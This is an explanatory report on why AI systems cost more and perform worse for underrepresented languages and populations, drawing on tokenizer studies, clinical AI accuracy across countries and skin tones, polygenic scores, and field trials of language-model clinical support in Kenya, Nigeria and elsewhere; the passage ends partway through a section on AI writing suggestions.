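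The difference arises before the model is trained. *The Nordic token tax* (Silfverström, 2026) explains how a developer builds the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The process starts with a list of single letters and a large body of text. It finds the two pieces that most often appear side by side, adds the combined piece to the list, and repeats this until the list is full, at about 200,000 entries for OpenAI's GPT-6.1. Words that are common in that text end up as single entries, while rare ones stay in fragments, so "meeting" is one token for GPT-6.1 and the Swedish *mötet* is two, *mö* and *tet*.

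When a tokenizer's vocabulary is built from mostly English text, most of its entries are English words. Amharic is at a further disadvantage because it has its own script. If the vocabulary has no entry for an Amharic character, many tokenizers split the character into the bytes that computers use to store it, so a single character can take three tokens.

When a language needs more tokens for the same text, the cost rises and less text fits within the limit a model can handle at once. A model with room for 200,000 tokens could hold about 15,000 sentences the length of CLEAR's example in English, but only about 2,600 in Amharic. Answers with more tokens also take longer to write. IT之家's *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on CLEAR's study, quotes an Indian investor who gives the example of a tutor. A good tutor remembers a pupil's past mistakes, and an AI tutor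 runs out of room for them sooner in languages that need more tokens.

CLEAR compared about 200 languages and found that one model needed up to 17 times as many tokens for some as for others. In *Language model tokenizers introduce unfairness between languages* (2023), Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues had already reported differences of up to 15 times, even though some of the tokenizers they tested were meant for many languages.

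Newer tokenizers have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Camara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, compared seven tokenizers from 2023 and 2024 on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. Amharic took ten times as many tokens as English in older tokenizers and 6.8 times as many in the newest commercial one. Camara had to correct for tokenizers that replace every unfamiliar character with the same "unknown" marker, since these can seem efficient because they discard the text.

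Using a language other than English costs more in rich countries too. Silfverström, whose company Klang sells AI software in the Nordic countries, sent 3,000 sentences to twelve new models and found that Swedish cost 32% to 68% more than English, and Finnish up to twice as much. Translations often run longer than the original, which may explain a little of the extra cost, but not a sixfold difference.

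### Scarce data and other causes

The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* gives the usual explanation for all these gaps, which is a shortage of text. Vukosi Marivate, who directs an AI institute at the University of Pretoria, told Marketplace that scarce data contribute to the difference in token costs.

A scarcity of training text seems to lower accuracy, but its effect is hard to isolate. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on exam questions in 16 African languages and found that accuracy was lower where words took more tokens, for every model and subject. A language with little text will get both a poor tokenizer and a poorly informed model, so high token counts and low accuracy would occur together even if neither caused the other. The tokenizer might still cause errors, since a word in six fragments is harder to learn from than a whole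 one. To find out, a developer would have to train two models on the same text with different tokenizers.

Some comparisons do separate the causes, at least for token counts. Asturian, a small language of northern Spain, was absent from the Common Crawl data that CLEAR used, yet its text takes fairly few tokens to process. It uses the Latin alphabet and shares many word fragments with relatives such as Italian. A language that lacks data therefore need not require many tokens if its script is common and a close relative has plenty of text.

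Camara's study suggests that developers' choices affect how many tokens a language needs. A vocabulary built from Portuguese, with no added Guarani or Quechua text, needed about 24% fewer tokens for these two Indigenous South American languages than global tokenizers did. Camara is developing a commercial system of this kind and so has a stake in the result. Tokenizer choice cannot entirely remove the disadvantage of an unusual script. Petrov and colleagues found more than fourfold differences in encoded length between some languages even in models that process text character by character or byte by byte.

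Work done after pretraining also affects how well models perform in different languages. Lundin and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, did better in both well-resourced and poorly resourced languages and narrowed the gap between them. In the election test, Gemini's score dropped more than 20 points in Spanish and GPT-5.5's dropped 7, though both could search the same web. Spanish speakers would probably benefit more if developers checked that their models' Spanish answers were complete than if there were more Spanish text.

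For Yoruba or Quechua, developers will need more text and speech as well. The Gates Foundation's September 2026 joint commitment, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, calls for data that communities provide with consent and tests that developers actually use. According to CODI, a coalition that signed it, more than 40 organisations aim to help 3.4 billion people use AI in their own language within five years. The Indian investor in IT之家's report suggests that such promises could be checked if each laboratory published, for every language, how well its models perform and what it costs to complete a task of the same difficulty.

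## Clinical AI outside the populations that supplied its data

Clinical systems are a better test of the four-step claim than chatbots because researchers can often check a model's answer against a biopsy or the judgment of several specialists, and they usually know which hospitals supplied its training data. Many clinical systems lose accuracy in new places. Some of that loss occurs because the training data included no local patients, but a lot of it also comes from unfamiliar diseases, cameras and clinic routines.

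### Systems already in use

*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, the 2026 review that ranks China first as a source of patients, also compares deployed systems with clinicians. The review started from 296,499 articles. Automatic classifiers narrowed these to 510 studies of systems that regulators had approved or hospitals were using, of which 171 reported enough about their patients and results. Those 171 covered 209,772 patients.

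Of the 164 studies that gave a location, 95.1% drew their patients from high-income or upper-middle-income countries. About eight studies came from lower-middle-income countries and none from low-income ones.

| Where the patients were | AI accuracy | Clinicians' accuracy | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country or city where the system was developed | 82.9% | 77.3% | Yes |
| Another country or city | 74.1% | 76.3% | No |
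| High- or upper-middle-income countries | 81.6% | 77.5% | Yes |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 76.7% | 82.2% | No |

The AI systems were more accurate than clinicians in-distribution but not out-of-distribution. Clinicians were about equally accurate in both sets of studies, so harder cases probably don't explain the AI systems' lower accuracy out-of-distribution. But the two sets cover different systems and diseases, and the reviewers did not follow one system from place to place. They also counted a move to another city in the same country as out-of-distribution, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of moving a system to another country.

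The reviewers call the result a "performance parity paradox" and argue that a system as good as a clinician could still help where specialists are scarce. This puts too much weight on the failure to find a difference. With so few cohorts from lower-middle-income countries, the clinicians' 5.5-point lead there could be chance or could be real and large. The reviewers also warn that overworked clinicians in poor countries may be easy to match, yet those clinicians were the most accurate of all in the reviewers' figures, perhaps because the hospitals that run such studies are unusually good.

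The comparison by race is weaker still. When a study did not report race, the reviewers inferred it from the country, so a European study could count all its patients as White. Accuracy is a crude measure for uncommon diseases, since a system that never detects a disease affecting 5% of patients is 95% accurate. The search ended in January 2024, so the review includes few language models, if any.

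### Skin colour and skin disease

Dermatology is the obvious place to look for an effect of patients' appearance, because the large public image archives mostly show light skin. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2021) introduced Diverse Dermatology Images, a test set of 656 images of light, medium and dark skin, each with a laboratory-confirmed diagnosis. It tested leading models on these images and measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. Scores were 29% to 40% lower than in the models' original tests, and both dark skin and uncommon diseases contributed to the drop.

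Later work found a smaller effect of skin colour. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found the same measure to be 0.07 lower on darker skin. Scores were highest in specialist clinics and lowest on smartphones. For SkinGPT-4, a model that combines images and text, *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases* (2025) reports differences of 0.10 to 0.15 between the lightest and darkest skin on common conditions such as eczema and psoriasis.

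Skin colour and disease tend to vary together, which makes these performance gaps hard to interpret. A model trained on pictures of skin cancer on pale European skin may do badly on a Malawian child with scabies either because of the child's skin colour or because the training pictures didn't include scabies.

Rikhye, Loh and colleagues tried to separate the two for a Google model in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2025). The model chooses among 419 skin conditions, and they counted it as correct if the right condition was among its top three. It scored 82.6% on held-out cases from its usual sources. On new cases from Stanford's clinics in California, it scored 73.6% on photographs taken by clinicians and 70.7% on those from patients. Infections such as shingles and ringworm were more common at Stanford than in the training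 data. When the researchers resampled the Stanford cases to match the training data's mix of diseases, the scores rose to 83.6% and 79.1%.

By that calculation, disease mix accounts for the whole loss on clinicians' photographs and about 70% of it on patients' photographs. But when the team also resampled the model's usual cases to match Stanford's mix, the score fell only from 82.6% to 78.9%, which would make disease mix responsible for a third to two-fifths of the loss. Both calculations are valid. They probably differ because the model also found some diseases harder to recognise in Stanford's photographs than in its own.

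Age, sex and skin type did not predict the model's errors. However, only about 4% of the patients with a recorded skin type had one of the two darkest types, so the study could easily have missed more frequent errors on dark skin. Google paid for the study, and Google employees helped to run it.

Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, ran a similar test with public models and a more extreme change of disease. They kept each model fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its output. A model specialised in skin cancer had a balanced accuracy (the average share correct across categories) of 0.62 on cancer archives and 0.21 on a collection dominated by everyday conditions, where guessing among the seven categories would have scored 0.14. On DDI, the gap between the best-served and worst-served skin tones was 0.10 to 0.18, depending on the model.

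Kunwor and colleagues conclude that disease matters more than skin tone. The ranking is plausible, but the reported contrast is exaggerated. Scores for the three other models, which had not specialised in cancer, also fell by 0.16 to 0.18, so part of the cancer model's drop probably reflects a harder test. The type of image also changed with the disease, because the cancer archives contain magnified dermatoscope images and the other collection contains ordinary photographs. The skin-tone gap is also uncertain. It is the best group's score minus the worst group's, so it can never be negative, and with 55 to 77 test images per group, chance alone would produce some gap. The worst-served group was the lightest-skinned for the cancer model and the darkest-skinned for a general-purpose model.

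General chatbots can now also read skin images. *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones* (Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, on 460 lesions with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses, 92 in each of five skin-tone groups. Given only magnified images, the model included the right diagnosis in its top three guesses for 70% of lesions in the darkest group and 66% in the lightest. The study found no systematic decline on darker skin.

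GPT-5.2 treated the skin-tone groups equally overall, but it performed poorly. It correctly judged whether a lesion was malignant 56% of the time, on a set in which about half of the lesions were. It caught 79% of the cancers in the darkest group and 48% in the lightest, the opposite of the usual worry that AI does worse on darker skin, though these figures are rough because each group had only 92 lesions. The study is also least informative about people with the very darkest skin, who are most often left out, because the dataset had only six lesions on such skin and the team merged them with the next group.

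### Cameras and clinics

AI for eye screening has been tested in more countries than almost any other medical AI. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and screening programmes look for this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, in photographs of the back of the eye. A system's performance is measured by its sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes it flags, and its specificity, the share of healthy eyes it clears.

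Google built its diabetic retinopathy system from more than 130,000 images in EyePACS, an American collection, and three datasets from Indian hospitals. Most of the earlier tests listed in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) measured how well the system detected at least moderate disease.

| Patients | Year | Sensitivity | Specificity |
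|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2016 | 90.3% | 98.1% |
| France | 2016 | 87.0% | 98.5% |
| India, two groups | 2019 | 88.9–93.0% | 92.2–97.8% |
| Thailand | 2019 | 96.9% | 95.6% |

The system did at least as well in Thailand as in the United States, although Thailand is not among the listed sources of its training data. This counts against the four-step claim. The tests used different versions and thresholds, so the ranking means little, but there is no sign of a sharp drop in performance in Thailand. Small bleeds and leaks in the retina presumably look much the same in both countries. *Effectiveness of AI-Based Tools in Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy* reports 91.4% sensitivity and 95.4% specificity for sight-threatening disease in a later trial within Thailand's national screening programme.

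Brant and colleagues then checked the system after it had screened about 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. In a random sample of 4,537 patients, it had 97.0% sensitivity and 96.4% specificity for severe disease. It graded four severe cases as moderate, but moderate cases also get a referral, so every patient in the sample with severe disease got one.

These figures cover only the photographs that the software could grade. The software rejected 20.9% of photographs, while specialists rejected 13.1%. It rejected about a third of those from patients over 60. Patients with rejected photographs also got a referral, which is safe but gives the eye hospital more work. The sample also left out photographs on which three specialists could not agree, so it was probably easier to grade than the photographs seen in ordinary practice. Google employees and the hospital group that uses the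 system carried out the study.

Studies often exclude poor-quality photographs. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a scoping review of poorer countries that found nearly 31 studies had done so. *From validation to public health impact* cites pooled results from 34 real-world studies, which showed 94% sensitivity and 89% specificity on gradable images. Country income and camera type explained part of the variation between those studies.

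Commercial systems can do far worse with a cheap camera and undilated pupils. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, invited four Indian companies and one foreign company to have their systems tested on 250 people with diabetes in northern India. One company declined, and another, whose system had approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, dropped out after early results showed low specificity. The remaining three systems had specificities ranging from 14% to 96%. One of them reported retinopathy in 89% of eyes, compared with 27% for the human graders, and would have sent nearly everyone to a specialist.

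All three remaining companies were apparently Indian, so a domestic developer does not guarantee a system that suits domestic clinics. The best of the three systems detected only 68% of the eyes that had any retinopathy, though this is a harder target than the severe disease in Tamil Nadu. Its developer spent four months modifying it before the team installed it at a health centre in Punjab. Agreement between the software and the specialists there rose from no better than chance in February to 0.71 in June, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The software received no further training in those months, and the team attributes the improvement to the optometrist getting better at taking the photographs.

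### Genetic distance

Biology is the mechanism for which the claim holds best. A polygenic score predicts a trait, such as height or the risk of diabetes, by adding up many small genetic effects:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_M x_M

Each x is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) of a genetic variant that a person carries, and each β is that variant's effect, estimated in a large study, usually of people with European ancestry.

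The estimates transfer badly for several reasons. Variants that lie close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so a study often identifies a variant that has no effect itself but is usually inherited with one that does. In another population the two may be inherited together less often, in which case the identified variant predicts little. European studies may also miss variants that are rare in Europe. A variant's effect can also depend on diet, medical care or other genes.

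Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, estimated accuracy for each person separately:

accuracy for person *i* = 1 − (uncertainty left about *i*'s genetic value) ÷ (variance of genetic values)

Researchers built genetic scores from 371,018 white British volunteers and applied them to 36,778 patients in Los Angeles. They placed everyone on 20 axes of genetic variation and measured each patient's distance from the centre of the British group. If genetic values have a variance of 1 and the training data leave an uncertainty of 0.8 about a patient's value, the score's accuracy for that patient is 0.2.

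Accuracy fell steadily with distance, with an average correlation of −0.95 across 84 traits. Even among patients with European ancestry, accuracy was 14% lower for the most distant tenth than for the closest tenth. It was about the same for those most distant Europeans as for the closest tenth of Hispanic patients, so grouping patients under a label such as "European" hides a gradual decline in accuracy.

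The decline also occurs when the reference group is not European. *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* reports that scores for smoking lost accuracy with distance from whichever ancestry group supplied the data. The correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.96 for scores from European data and only −0.33 for scores from African data.

However, Ding and colleagues estimated expected accuracy, using a formula that assumes each variant has the same effect in everyone. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, instead measured how far off the predictions were for 69,500 people in the UK Biobank, a British research database. For height, genetic distance explained only 0.51% of the variation in individual errors. For most of the 15 traits they studied, neighborhood deprivation explained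 more of the variation than genetic distance did.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a score explains 20% of the variation in height in one group and 5% in another. The average squared errors, standardized, would be 0.80 and 0.95, a small difference compared with the spread of errors within each group. Genetic distance would then be a poor predictor of any one person's error, even though the score explained four times as much variation in the first group. Predictions for 11 of the 15 traits were worse for people in poorer areas, which is harder to reconcile with a purely genetic explanation.

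How a score's performance changes with genetic distance also varies by trait. For white blood cell counts, accuracy fell almost to zero at short genetic distances, possibly because variants that affect immunity change quickly as populations adapt to local diseases. For type 2 diabetes, the score identified a larger share of cases as distance increased.

In *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes*, Alemu, Young and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the causes of this loss in accuracy. Polygenic scores built from European data kept roughly a quarter of their accuracy in people of African ancestry, a third in East Asians and half in South Asians. Differences in the frequency of genetic variants, and in which variants are inherited together, explained 82% of the loss for African ancestry but only 34% for East Asian and 25% for South Asian ancestry.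 The estimate for African ancestry is close to the 70% to 80% that Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) reported in *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores* for traits such as body mass index.

Some of the remainder may come from the original participants' environment. Scores built from comparisons within families remove much of that influence. For body mass index in people of African ancestry, such a score kept 34% of its accuracy in Europeans, while the ordinary score kept 5%.

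### Language models and local medicine

Wong's triage test suggests that a chatbot can understand a patient's symptoms and still give advice that suits another country. For example, the painkiller that Americans call acetaminophen is called paracetamol in most other countries. Guidelines also differ for good reasons. A child with a fever in Malawi needs a malaria test, which would usually be pointless in Ohio.

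Following medical advice can also require certain equipment. *A perspective on AI implementation in medical imaging in LMICs* (Marey, Ambrozaite et al., 2025) reports that sub-Saharan Africa had 0.3 MRI scanners per million people in 2021, and that 11 of its countries had none. Patients there may be unable to act on a medically correct recommendation to get an MRI scan.

Most medical tests for language models come from American licensing exams, which cannot reveal problems specific to other populations. In 2024, Olatunji and colleagues released AfriMed-QA, a set of about 15,000 questions in English from more than 60 medical schools in 16 African countries. The 30 models they tested scored lower on its multiple-choice questions than on American exam questions. Models specialised in medicine did worse than general ones, and small models that could run without a good internet connection struggled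 to pass. Yet members of the public who compared answers tended to prefer the models' to the clinicians'.

A similar gap appeared in 2023, when Google's Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on American licensing questions and 72.3% on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian entrance exams for specialist training. All these models are now out of date, and newer ones would probably score higher on every test. The gap is also hard to interpret because nobody matched the exams for difficulty. Medical schools around the world teach much the same anatomy and pharmacology, so a question written in Lagos may not test anything specific to Nigeria.

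A better test would give a model the same patient description several times, changing only the country, and ask doctors in each country whether the recommended drugs, doses and referrals were available and appropriate. This would help distinguish the model's medical knowledge from its assumptions about the clinic.

### What local data add, and what they cost

If missing data cause the gaps, adding the data should close them. For skin colour this has worked on a small scale. *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), the later version of Daneshjou and colleagues' work, reports that fine-tuning on the DDI images closed the gap between light and dark skin. Training methods meant to make models more robust had not closed it without diverse images. But the test images came from the same small American collection as the new training images, so the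 result may not hold in a clinic in Nairobi.

Rikhye and colleagues used up to a fifth of the Stanford cases to make the changes and the rest to test which additions helped most.

| Change to the model | Accuracy, clinicians' photographs | Accuracy, patients' photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| Adjust its confidence to the new mix of diseases | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Retrain with randomly chosen local cases | 74.2% | 77.1% |
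| Retrain with local cases, mostly of diseases rare in the original data | 83.7% | 80.2% |
| Retrain only the last layer on such cases and adjust its confidence | 85.9% | 84.2% |

Adding random local cases helped less than adjusting the model for how likely each disease was. Adding cases chosen by diagnosis helped most. Retraining only the last layer took much less computing than retraining the whole model. The main demand was on experts' time, because three dermatologists had to diagnose every case.

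A clinic with fewer resources might manage with less labelled data. Kunwor and colleagues found that ten labelled images per category worked about as well as their full training set if the starting model already had broad training in dermatology, though balanced accuracy was still only 0.41. Ten images per category did not improve the model specialised in cancer.

Collecting images in Africa can fill gaps in both the skin colours and the diseases that datasets cover. *PASSION for Dermatology* (2024) describes 4,901 photographs of 1,653 patients in sub-Saharan Africa, covering eczema, fungal infections, scabies and impetigo, the most common skin conditions in children there. The continent has fewer than one dermatologist per million people, so the specialists who can label such images are urgently needed for other work. Researchers in another African project used only about 60 local scans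 to adapt a general image model to outline brain tumours, and Marey and colleagues report high accuracy.

Federated learning could let hospitals train a shared model without exporting scans. The largest test was a 2022 study by Pati and colleagues, in which 71 institutions on six continents jointly trained a model on scans of 6,314 people with brain tumours. The model was 33% better than one trained on public data at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons target. The public data came from only 231 patients, so the gain may come from having more patients rather than more countries. Each hospital still had to label its scans, install the software and provide computing power. Marey and colleagues recommend federated learning for poorer countries but give no results from such a project.

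In genetics, diverse data produce large relative gains in predictive accuracy, but from a very low starting point. *Multi-trait polygenic risk scores improve genomic prediction of atrial fibrillation* describes ancestry-specific scores for this heart rhythm disorder. The scores explained 71% more of the variation than before in South Asians and 56% more in people of African ancestry. For the African group, the area under the ROC curve was still only 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. The scores performed about as well in East Asians as in Europeans, at 0.65 to 0.68, partly because of data from BioBank Japan. For this disease, data from related populations may therefore partly replace the genetic data that China keeps within its borders.

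Matching the data closely to the population can matter more than having more data. *KidneyGenAfrica multi-cohort Genome-wide association study and polygenic prediction of kidney function* reports that, in an African cohort, genetic scores based on Southern African data predicted kidney function better than scores based on pan-African or mixed-ancestry data. But even the best score explained only 0.11% of the variation, so it has no clinical use yet. Prediction is further along for other traits. According to *Driving Global Health equity and precision medicine through African genomic data*, scores based on African data predicted blood fats in sub-Saharan Africans better than European scores did, while using fewer genetic variants.

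A model trained on data from several populations can still be less accurate for some of them. The best score in *A multi-ancestry polygenic risk score for body mass index* explained 9.88% of the variation in BMI in Europeans and 2.60% in people of African ancestry. The studies behind the score had found 5,875 relevant variants in Europeans and 945 in Africans, probably because more Europeans had taken part.

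Medical AI can work well in poorer countries when data from them are plentiful, as tuberculosis software shows. The disease is rare in rich countries, so developers had good reason to train on chest X-rays from places where it is common. In 2021, Qin and colleagues tested five commercial programs on 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. All five outperformed the local radiologists who read the same X-rays. Two of them, qXR from India and CAD4TB from the Netherlands, met the World Health Organization's target for deciding who needs a laboratory test, which is to find at least 90% of cases with a specificity of at least 70%. All five did worse on people over 60 and on those who had had tuberculosis before. Also in 2021, the WHO endorsed such software for people aged 15 and over.

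This success fits the claim but does not isolate the effect of the data. The five companies differed in much more than their X-rays, and none published a version trained only on patients from rich countries. Clinics also have to choose the score above which a patient goes for a laboratory test, and a threshold that works in Dhaka may miss cases or lead to unnecessary tests elsewhere. Checking the threshold requires local X-rays with laboratory results, even if the software needs no retraining.

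### Missing people or different hospitals?

Moving a model to a new hospital changes the patients, machines, labels and care all at once, so a drop in accuracy could come from any of them. For example, image models can infer a patient's race from a chest X-ray with high accuracy. Marey and colleagues cite follow-up work that traced much of the difference in performance between racial groups to how and where technicians took the X-rays, an effect that could be mistaken for differences in patients' bodies.

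Inclusion in the data also doesn't guarantee good service. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* cites repeated findings that models miss disease more often in some patient groups in two large American X-ray collections. Newer, more general models show the same problem, and it can be worse for Black women. These patients live in a country that supplies more medical data than almost any other, so either the American data include too few of them or the records contain mistakes.

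A population's absence from training data can cause a model to fail on unfamiliar diseases, even if skin colour has no effect. A training set may lack scabies, for example, because it lacks patients from places where scabies is common. Rikhye and colleagues' finding that the model failed on unfamiliar diseases rather than unfamiliar people therefore does not necessarily count against the claim. However, a developer could fill the gap with pictures of scabies from anywhere, whereas a polygenic score for Malawians needs DNA from Malawians or their close genetic relatives.

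All of these remedies depend on accurate labels. Daneshjou and colleagues found that dermatologists, who often label the training images, were less accurate on dark skin and uncommon diseases. A model trained on new photographs that they label by eye would learn those mistakes. DDI avoided this problem by basing its labels on biopsies, but biopsies are hard to obtain where dermatologists and laboratories are scarce.

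## What happens when underrepresented people use the systems

An AI system that loses accuracy in a new country may still be better than what people there had before. Suppose hospitals in countries A and B both adopt a diagnostic system trained mostly on patients in A. Even if the system is less accurate in B, it may still improve diagnosis there. Testing the system alone cannot show whether it does, because the test doesn't measure how well people manage without it.

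| Correct diagnoses per 100 patients | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 80 | 50 |
| Clinicians with the system | 86 | 64 |
| Clinicians with a version that also learned from B's records | 86 | 74 |

With the system, patients in country B get 22 fewer correct diagnoses per 100 patients than those in country A, but 14 more than before, which is a larger gain than in country A. They would get another 10 if the missing records were available, as the difference between the last two rows shows. Field trials usually compare only the first two rows, so they can detect a benefit but not whether missing data made it smaller.

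### Clinics in Nairobi

The largest study took place at Penda Health, a private network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship rather than a medical degree. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult, a tool that runs OpenAI's GPT-4o in the background of the medical record. It shows a green, yellow or red signal as the clinician fills in the record, and the clinician has to acknowledge a red one before continuing.

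Independent physicians who read the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. That is about one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients of clinicians with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. All but one of the authors worked for Penda or OpenAI, which sells the model.

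Penda worked hard to fit the tool to its clinics. The prompt summarised clinical guidelines, described Penda's own practice and gave examples of each colour of warning. Early versions showed too many red warnings about incomplete patient histories, so the team made the tool more lenient. The benefit grew after Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool. Penda was also unusually well prepared, because simple rule-based reminders and other quality work had already raised its adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%.

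A randomised trial in the same network used a stricter main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. The trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The prompt included instructions meant to keep GPT-4o's advice in line with Kenya's national treatment guidelines.

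Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without the tool. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 585 patients without the tool and 90 with it. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

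Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 2,000 of the trial's records and more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. The model cost about four US cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the Gates Foundation funded the trial and that PATH, a global health non-profit, sponsored it. Three people from Penda who co-wrote the earlier study also took part in this one.

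### A second opinion in Kano

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested a model's advice in Nigeria without letting it affect anyone's treatment. Community health workers at two private clinics in Kano examined 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each, read the model's comments and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated each patient and later judged both plans, usually without knowing which was which. The Gates Foundation and the World Bank paid for the study.

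The health workers reported that the model had helped them provide better care for 95% of patients, and they changed their prescriptions for 54%. But the physicians found errors in about 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. The revised plans were slightly less likely to leave out a needed medicine and slightly more likely to include a useless test. After reading the model's comments, health workers added 27 tests for anaemia, and one was positive.

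Academic physicians who only read the notes were much more impressed. They reviewed notes for 59 patients, chosen mainly because the treating physician had seen a serious problem or a large change, and found errors in 63% of the original plans and about 48% of the revised ones. Similarly, the studies in Nairobi showed clearer gains in written records than in patient outcomes. Language models are good at making notes complete, and a reader may mistake a complete note for good care. But the academic physicians had more training than the treating ones, so they may also have noticed risks the others missed.

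The page-long prompt in Kano listed the tests the clinic could do, ruled out imaging and gave local rules, such as treating malaria only after a positive test. It also made high blood pressure a low priority unless the patient had signs of severe heart disease. Yet a sample reply in the paper lists the patient's blood pressure first and says it "needs urgent attention", partly because the planned painkiller could raise it further. Much of the academic physicians' preference for the revised plans came from cases of uncontrolled high blood pressure, although the two groups of physicians disagreed about how much those patients would gain. The instruction does not seem to have fully replaced the model's usual priorities.

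### Larger gains on written cases

Trials that use written cases instead of patients report much larger benefits. In *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making*, 249 physicians in three countries worked through standardised cases with or without GPT-4o. Access to the model raised scores by 18% in Kenya, 10.7% in Indonesia and 7.2% in the Netherlands, and narrowed the gap between Kenyan and Dutch physicians.

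If a simple version of the four-step claim were true, the Dutch physicians would have gained most. But physicians with lower scores have more room to improve, and a standardised case may leave out local complications, such as which drugs the nearest pharmacy has in stock. The result shows that a lack of local data does not prevent a large benefit, but not how much larger the benefit would have been with more Kenyan data.

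A trial in Pakistan found an even bigger effect. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that physicians with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on written cases, while those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. All 58 had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to recognise its mistakes. A trial in Kolkata may provide evidence from patients in South Asia. Researchers there are testing nurses who work with a language model, and the trial listing site DecenTrialz shows the trial as still recruiting.

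*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares five models' answers with those of local clinicians on 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda. According to a summary by CHW Central (2026), the models' answers were generally better and far cheaper than the clinicians', but slightly worse in the local language than in English. A Rwandan health worker who asks in the local language may therefore get a worse answer than one who asks in English, but still a better one than a local clinician would have given.

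### How well people check the model

The trials provide only limited evidence that clinicians catch the models' mistakes, which might explain how the models can help despite a lack of local data. In Kano, 53% of the model's suggested changes would have brought the plan closer to the physician's. Among the suggestions that health workers followed, the figure was 58%, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the good advice.

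Clinicians in Nairobi often did not follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the randomised trial and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of these cases, and the experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72%. Better use of the warnings might have produced a larger benefit without any change to the model.

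The Pakistani physicians using GPT-4o also scored 11.5 percentage points lower than GPT-4o alone. LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers led the trial, reports that physicians outperformed the model in 31% of cases, which involved warning signs and contextual details that the model seemed to have missed. On average, though, physicians in this trial lost more by departing from the model's answers than they gained.

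Clinicians also contribute by examining the patient and deciding what to write down, probably in English even when the patient has spoken Hausa or Swahili. A model can then work in its strongest language on symptoms that a trained person has already picked out. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the physicians' descriptions of patients instead of the health workers', its advice on laboratory tests moved somewhat closer to the physicians' decisions. A patient who types symptoms into a chatbot at home has no such help, so the clinic trials provide little evidence of how well that patient would do.

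### Writing with someone else's suggestions

An experiment on writing shows more clearly what happens without adaptation. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans online. Each participant wrote short texts in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, plus a request to a boss for two weeks' leave. About half saw suggestions from GPT-4o in grey as they typed. The researchers deliberately did not tell the model where the writer lived.

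| Average time per text | Without AI | With AI | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indians | 278 seconds | 180 seconds | 35% |
| Americans | 232 seconds | 161 seconds | 30% |

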